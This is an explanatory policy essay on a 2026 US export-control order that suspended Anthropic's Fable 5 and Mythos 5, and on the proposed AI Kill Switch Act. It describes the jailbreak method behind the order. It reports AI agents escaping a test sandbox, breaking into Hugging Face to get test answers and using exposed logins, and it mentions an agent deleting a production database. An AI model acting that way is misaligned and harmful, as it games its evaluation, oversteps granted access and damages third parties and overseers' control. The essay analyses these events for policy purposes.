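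Officials may also be reluctant to halt what they have licensed, because doing so suggests that they made a mistake. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, since neither the NRC nor the FAA admitted to it. The Romans did not let a consul appoint himself dictator, and there is a similar case for not leaving a halt entirely to the officials who approved the product. A separate office could have its own power to order a short halt, though it would know less about the product and so would sometimes stop a safe one. Foreign regulators played this role for the MAX, though nobody had planned it, and correctly grounded the plane between a few hours and two days before the FAA did.

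### How a model differs from a reactor or an aircraft

The European Union can already order the recall of a general-purpose model, and Anthropic has proposed a regime for frontier AI modelled on aviation. The analogy with aviation is reasonable in some respects. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was better understood by its developer than by the regulator, and it acted on its own in a situation that the tests had not covered properly. Stopping a hosted model is also easier than stopping a reactor, which needs cooling long after it shuts down.

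The main difference from AI is in what regulators can measure. Engineers know how thick a reactor head should be and at what stress a pipe will fail. In 1979 the NRC could shut five reactors over a calculation error because everyone agreed on the correct method. There is no comparable method for calculating how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon or to resist its operators. An AI regulator would have less certain evidence than the NRC had in 2001, when its staff were already reluctant to act. The Catch-22 is less severe for AI, since testers can examine a model while it is in use. But a regulator that waited for proof of a rare and catastrophic failure would not have it until the failure happened.

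Aviation also has a long record of accidents. The FAA could compare two crashes of the same aircraft type and find that they matched. Catastrophic failures of frontier models have so far been too few for such comparisons, and developers replace each model before much of a record accumulates. A regulator would have to rely more on near misses, which it would learn about only if developers had to report them.

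Finally, any country could ground the MAX in its own airspace, and cautious governments that acted before the FAA protected their own passengers without its consent. A foreign government can block its residents' access to a hosted AI model, but only the developer, the owner of the machines, or a government with authority over one of them can stop the model from running.

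## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The United States can give orders to most of the companies that run frontier models. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to make one of them withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The government had applied them to AI chips but had never enforced them against access to a model. The order lasted 18 days. No court ruled on whether it was lawful, and the government and the company never publicly agreed on how dangerous the models had been.

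### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

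On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) uses sources on both sides to reconstruct what followed. At least five other companies called senior officials, who spent hours early on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

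Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy Bloomberg had seen. It covered people in allied countries, foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

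Mythos came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex named more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). It is a little surprising that the model with fewer safeguards returned first, but officials seem to have cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do.

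Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm was not a neutral observer, since it had represented a customer that sued over the order, but neither the government nor Anthropic has published any such criteria.

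In its own announcement, Anthropic went further, promising government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company therefore took on continuing duties after an order that began with one suspected fault.

### How a trade law became a shutdown power

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports of civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. BIS normally controls a technology by adding it to a published list. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

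BIS can skip most of this by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to write a general rule. Rozenshtein explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. At a July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had preceded the June letter and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

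Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the closest reading of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, might use. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he feared these services could obtain the models. Yet he restricted access for foreigners from every country and did not identify any military intelligence use for the models.

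Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies such a technology. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no such review. He may be right about the first provision Lutnick cited, but his answer does not obviously settle the question for this section.

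The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a file containing a model's weights, the law can treat Anthropic as having sent the weights to Canada.

The rule applies much more clearly to the engineer than to a customer. Customers never receive the weights, and *Harvard Law Review* gives three reasons to doubt that answering their questions is a "release" of the model. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Finally, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer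 can partly work out the source code from it.

The government's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. With enough access, a customer could copy much of what makes the model valuable. But the same is true of object code, which the regulations exclude.

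Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers, such as working attack code, could instead count as controlled technology. This would justify making Anthropic filter those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if the filters did not work, so the legal question partly depends on the disputed facts. He also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Its supporters evidently doubted that existing law already covered such use.

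Commerce could probably restrict which Anthropic employees handled the weights, but its authority to cut off ordinary users was doubtful. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside (The Next Web (2026)), but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies, so Legion might have lost without the court deciding what counts as an export.

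Anthropic had the most to gain from a lawsuit but never filed one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that an open fight with the government could have interfered with the sale. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its models were restored in less than three weeks. A lawsuit might well have taken longer, as the tariff cases did, but settling left the government free to use the same legal theory in the next dispute.

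### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council, defended the order on X the day after it was issued. He wrote that a trusted partner of the government and Anthropic had broken through Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that he hoped Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. He said the jailbreak exposed something close to a usable cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have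 avoided the order by taking the warning seriously and moving to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had described it only verbally. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

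The security expert Katie Moussouris, with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, largely agreed. According to her account, as summarised by the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with deliberately planted ones, and asked several Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when the researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", it did. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris thought the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated.

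By 30 June Anthropic had tested the report's findings on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. The post also disclosed that Fable had once written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw it had found, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. This makes Sacks's alarm easier to understand, but every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

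Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. These criteria help explain the dispute over the Amazon technique. It was a three-word prompt, very easy to find and use, so an official could reasonably find it frightening. But it seems to have added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with other models. No agreed scale existed in June, so neither side could show that the other was weighing the criteria wrongly.

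The published evidence favors Anthropic in the dispute over this jailbreak, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published none of its own. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office within Commerce. According to Anthropic, that office tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but they are hard to reconcile without seeing the tests.

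The two sides also disagree about how much time and information Anthropic had. The government says Anthropic refused a reasonable request. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi infers from press reports that the company asked for details instead of hurrying to obey, and that officials took this for a lack of seriousness. He criticizes the order but warns against assuming that the company will be right next time, because sooner or later a developer will insist that everything is fine and be badly wrong.

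The decision is therefore worth judging separately from how the facts turned out, and there is a real case for halting first and investigating afterwards. Officials had a report from a credible company about a three-day-old model. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable yet, and they had earlier models to fall back on, so a short stop was less disruptive then than it would have been later. The FAA had been criticised for waiting in a similar position after the first 737 MAX crash.

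The form of the halt is much harder to defend. The eventual fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. An AI regulator could have ordered Anthropic to send all requests to repair code to the older model until the classifier was ready. Export law sorts people by nationality, which had little to do with a flaw in how the model handled code, so Lutnick had no precise tool for the problem.

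### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the government were already in court when the letter arrived. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which keeps a supplier out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

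Two courts reached different results. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after taking two of the three measures. The judge also noted that Hegseth's threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

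On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, after weighing a limited financial loss for one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

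Neither ruling concerned the June order, but the dispute is the main reason people suspected the order was a punishment. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, but an administration official told Axios that this was because no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos.

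Several facts suggest the order was not purely retaliation. One of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm, officials asked the company to act before ordering it to, and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Mixed motives seem plausible to me, since Commerce and the Pentagon could have had different reasons. Because Commerce did not publish its threshold beforehand, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic's models exceeded it while others did not, so the government had no way to prove it had acted in good faith, even if it had.

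### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

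The June letter did not legally contradict the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance, though critics see it as a flat contradiction. The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The voluntary framework did not yet exist when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his letter changed what "voluntary" meant to the next developer.

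That developer, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to start this way. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone and wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

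In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The executive decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public, without a statute from Congress. One person familiar with the June order had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime."

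The table compares the order to Anthropic with the request to OpenAI.

| Question | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Feared diversion to foreign military intelligence, after a jailbreak report | A planned release, with no published threshold |
| Decider | Commerce secretary | Administration officials |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and unpublished government assessments | At least OpenAI's own preview for officials |
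| Speed | About a day after Amazon's call | Before the release |
| Reach | All foreign nationals, and in practice all users | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| Review | A customer's lawsuit, dropped before any ruling | No formal decision to challenge |
| End | When the secretary was satisfied | When officials approved a wider launch |

For 18 days Anthropic was under a licence requirement in the strict sense. OpenAI was not, and could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's if it did. Kessler said in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the path in the executive order. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. So Conner is right about the practical effect, at least for the most capable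 models. His term is slightly generous, because a licensing system would normally give the developer a published standard, a deadline for an answer and somewhere to appeal.

The administration has a stronger case than its critics usually allow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. A credible threat of government action closes those gaps without a new agency or years of rulemaking, and it affects very few companies. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Senior officials also took the danger seriously. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Even Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate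 and that another administration might have done the same.

This argument defends the government's speed and flexibility, but neither depended on secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor immediately, but it must state its grounds and offer a hearing afterwards. Commerce could have given Anthropic the evidence on the day of the order and published a summary later. Without such disclosure, Conner warns, a president could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or delay one company's release to help a rival. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's position is close to this. Two days before he received the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models,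 with protection against arbitrary decisions.

### Allies, cyber defenders and rivals

The order cut off banks, software companies and allied governments that it was meant to protect and that had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. They lost access without warning, although they were using Mythos legitimately and the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired during the 18 days, so the size of the harm is unknown. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had still not regained permission to serve all its foreign Glasswing partners, but it was working with officials to expand access.

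The damage to trust abroad is easier to document. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Members of the European Parliament and national politicians drew similar conclusions about a "kill switch" in Washington. The article also notes the order's awkward timing. On 5 June, Trump had signed a memorandum declaring that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, and a week later his government made a company disable AI systems on which American allies depended.

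Rival developers used the order to promote their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe how the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the order, but a model takes more than a day to build, so the order can explain the advertising better than the models. They also report that the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so the order gave foreign customers another reason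 to make a switch that many were already making.

Downloadable models also weakened the case for the order as a precaution. If customers who lose access to an American model switch to one they can download, no government can later shut off their copies. A shutdown can then leave officials with less control than before, particularly if other models can do the same things.

### Other laws, and whether the power has been used again

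No other available statute would have fitted much better. Commerce could have put the models on the control list, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned in May 2025. IEEPA, the emergency statute behind the 2025 tariffs, allows sanctions on some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on threats to information technology mainly concerns imports from foreign adversaries. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies supply things, and Hegseth had wanted to use it to get more of Claude. Procurement law lets the government stop using a model, but not stop others from using it.

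Commerce does not appear to have publicly used an "is informed" letter against another AI model by early December 2026. These letters are private unless the recipient or a journalist reveals them, so the absence of known letters is weaker evidence of restraint than an absence of published orders would be. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a broad rule that restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Commerce will therefore probably have to rely on a letter again if it wants to stop another model.

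During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify which users are American before another order arrives, Americans could keep their access next time while everyone else loses it, and fewer voters would have a reason to complain.

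## The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, as H.R. 9917. The bill would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. Lieu argued in an opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), that in June officials had to choose between leaving the models alone and causing a worldwide outage. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. The bill sets out a procedure with deadlines and a route to court, but its definition of an emergency would probably have excluded both of the incidents that Lieu and Moran cited when they introduced it.

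### Which companies it covers

The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the law through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. The law would cover any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. It would bind a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

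When a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of training it allows changes with computing prices. If one developer trains a model with computing power that rents for $150 million and cloud prices then halve, a rival can do the same amount of training for $75 million and stay outside the law. The leading developers will probably keep spending more, so the threshold should still cover them. It could miss companies a year or two behind, whose models may be as dangerous as the ones that worried Congress in 2026.

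The Act's text doesn't make clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's frontier models together. If it applies to each model separately, the developer of a model released in June would owe no duties for it until the following January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in the previous calendar year. By then the model may be out of date. If the test applies to all the models together, a large developer is bound from the day of release. The sponsors presumably meant the second reading.

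The AI Kill Switch Act would require CISA to update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The agency would consider the burden on small businesses, the relevance to national security and how developers make their weights available. Regular updates are sensible because any fixed numerical threshold will soon be out of date. They would also let an administration extend the law to a company, or exempt one, without asking Congress.

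### What the company must be able to do

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, also lists throttling as a requirement, but the bill itself only requires CISA to consider mandating it. CISA would also only have to consider requiring companies to be able to disable a single capability or move customers to an earlier version, which are the measures an official would most often want.

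Much of the bill consists of standing duties, although its sponsors present it as an answer to emergencies. Companies would have to maintain the switch every day and report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. CISA would write new rules every year and could demand documents and sworn testimony at any time. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

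After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, CISA must verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or the system's own data. The bill does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency, though CISA could add such a test by rule. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception would cover a switch that failed on the day of an order.

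### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Unintended conduct by a system is covered if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. An incident is also covered if a lawful instruction to shut a system down is sabotaged or interfered with, or if a system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Incidents are not covered if they happen during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing".

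Officials could not use the power on the basis of a risk alone. Lieu's description of it as a power over models that pose "a catastrophic risk" wrongly suggests that they could act before anything has happened. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the passage about the milder measures that CISA should consider.

This trigger can be met before any harm occurs, because only the category for deaths and damage requires it. If a deployed model hid its actions from its monitors, the Secretary could act much earlier than Ackerman's trigger would allow. But the bill rules out an order based on what a model can do. If testers established that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait until the model misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lieu compares the bill to the recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Those recall powers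 go further, since regulators can recall a car with faulty brakes before it crashes.

There are good reasons to treat test results differently. If a company could lose its product over a bad result, it would have a reason to test less. A model may also misbehave only because testers pushed it to, which was also a weakness of the evidence in the first NPD case. But the bill could have dealt with this by protecting companies from penalties for what their tests reveal, while still letting officials rely on the results.

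### After an order

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

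Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under the bill, the company would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Sunday to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have had until the following Friday to reply. The deadline for going to court would have been 11 August, six weeks after the actual controls ended.

| Question | Answer in H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred |
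| Decider | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Evidence | No stated standard |
| Speed | No waiting period before an order |
| Reach | From a single account to a company's whole system |
| Review | The Secretary within days, then the D.C. Circuit |
| End | No date and no test for restarting |

An order would have no end date and would need no vote to continue. The developer could formally ask the Secretary to reconsider only within two days, probably before it had worked out what went wrong. A developer that repaired its model a month later could ask to restart it, but the Secretary would have no deadline for replying and no published standard to apply. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the order, but the bill gives Congress no special procedure for ending it.

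Rossiter wanted to keep the person who declares an emergency separate from the person who uses the power. Under the bill, the same official finds that an incident has occurred, issues the order and decides the first appeal. That leaves the D.C. Circuit as the only outside check. Treating an unanswered appeal as denied would stop the Secretary from delaying a lawsuit by never responding, but it would leave the judges no reasoned reply to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for the court to rule. Appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order during a case, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Only the company under the order can go to the court under the bill, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June restrictions, could not.

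### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It prompted them to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to a company post quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The test took place in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

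Lieu writes that the quickest way to pass was to find the answers online. The AI agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to get the answers, taking tens of thousands of actions. OpenAI's researchers later found that several agents had shared messages about vulnerabilities and successful attacks. The agents had run unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that Lieu's office published on its website. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it was strengthening its protections.

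The bill probably doesn't address "the problems caused by" this breach, although according to the press release it does. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. The Secretary's lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. This is a fair argument, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

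Even if the exclusion did not apply, the agents' goal would complicate the legal case. Lieu writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework" and meant no harm. That makes the breach more worrying for safety, but a loss-of-control scenario requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI intended its models to pass the test, though not by stealing from another company. The Secretary would have to argue that breaking into Hugging Face was a separate goal, or that getting past the sandbox amounted to altering a safety restriction.

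It is also unclear whether the law would have covered both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already begun offering to customers, and the other model, which was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties. That seems the more natural reading, but the $100 million test itself contains no such condition. The law might therefore also cover the unreleased models of a company that qualifies through its commercial products.

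The bill may fit poorly because it was drafted before OpenAI's disclosure. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

The reporting deadline would also have helped little during the breach. If OpenAI had first noticed the escape after four days, it could lawfully have waited until day 19 to tell CISA. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting, arguing that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient. Making reports compulsory is an improvement, but a report meant to inform an emergency order needs to arrive within hours.

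Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The agents got out because their sandbox failed. Shutting down public access to GPT-5.6 would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test, without fixing the sandbox. An inspector who checked the sandbox beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing the escape.

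### The Fable 5 jailbreak

The sponsors say the bill also addresses models with "insufficient guardrails", which is how they describe the problem with Fable 5. None of the four kinds of incident matches that problem. Nobody reported deaths or large losses from the jailbreak, and Fable neither resisted a shutdown nor hid anything from a monitor.

The government's best argument would be loss of control, since a jailbroken model does something its developer tried to prevent and so, in a sense, pursues an unintended goal. But Fable did what its user asked, and the user got around the safeguards. If this counted as loss of control, every successful jailbreak of a covered model would give the Secretary grounds for an order. Amazon's researchers also appear to have found the technique through structured testing, which would be a second reason to exclude the incident. If the revenue test applies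 to each model separately, there is a third reason, because Fable was three days old and had earned nothing in 2025.

So the bill would neither have authorised the June order nor prevented it. It leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so officials determined to stop Fable would have written the same letter. People who think the order was a mistake may see the bill's narrow definition as a strength, but with that definition the bill does not fix the problem Lieu describes, of a government improvising with trade law.

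If officials could have used the bill, they would have had better tools than Lutnick did, because CISA's rules could have required Anthropic to be able to disable a capability or return customers to an earlier model.

### What defying an order would cost

A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. The same fine would be a greater burden for a small company than for a large one.

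| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million compared with a day's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 15 times |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Equal |
| $50 billion | $137 million | About 15 per cent |

Defying an order would ruin a company at the bottom of the bill's revenue range, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue might find it cheaper to defy the order than to obey it. If an order stopped all its models for 30 days, the company would lose about $4.1 billion in sales, whereas the maximum penalty for the same period would be $600 million. Obeying would cost less than the full value of the lost sales, because stopped models use no electricity. But even if the company saved 80 cents for every dollar of lost sales, obeying would cost $27 million a day, compared with a maximum penalty of $20 million a day.

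Besides imposing a penalty, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could then order the company to comply. Executives would be far more reluctant to defy a judge than to pay a fine. But a lawsuit takes time, and so does the penalty, which the Secretary may impose only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress could make the penalty a stronger deterrent for large companies by setting the maximum as a share of revenue.

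### Vague triggers

Klaassen and Frazier want lawmakers to be clear about who would use a kill switch, on what and when. The bill is clear about who, naming an official and the companies that must obey. It is also clear enough about what an order may shut off, apart from the doubt about unreleased models. Their complaint is strongest about when a kill switch would be used.

Lieu mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. If the model behind it met the bill's thresholds, the Secretary could plausibly call this a loss of control, because the agent acted contrary to its instructions in a "high-stakes context". The definition includes no minimum amount of harm, so an incident that affected one customer could give the Secretary power over a model with millions of users. The same definition might not cover the Hugging Face breach.

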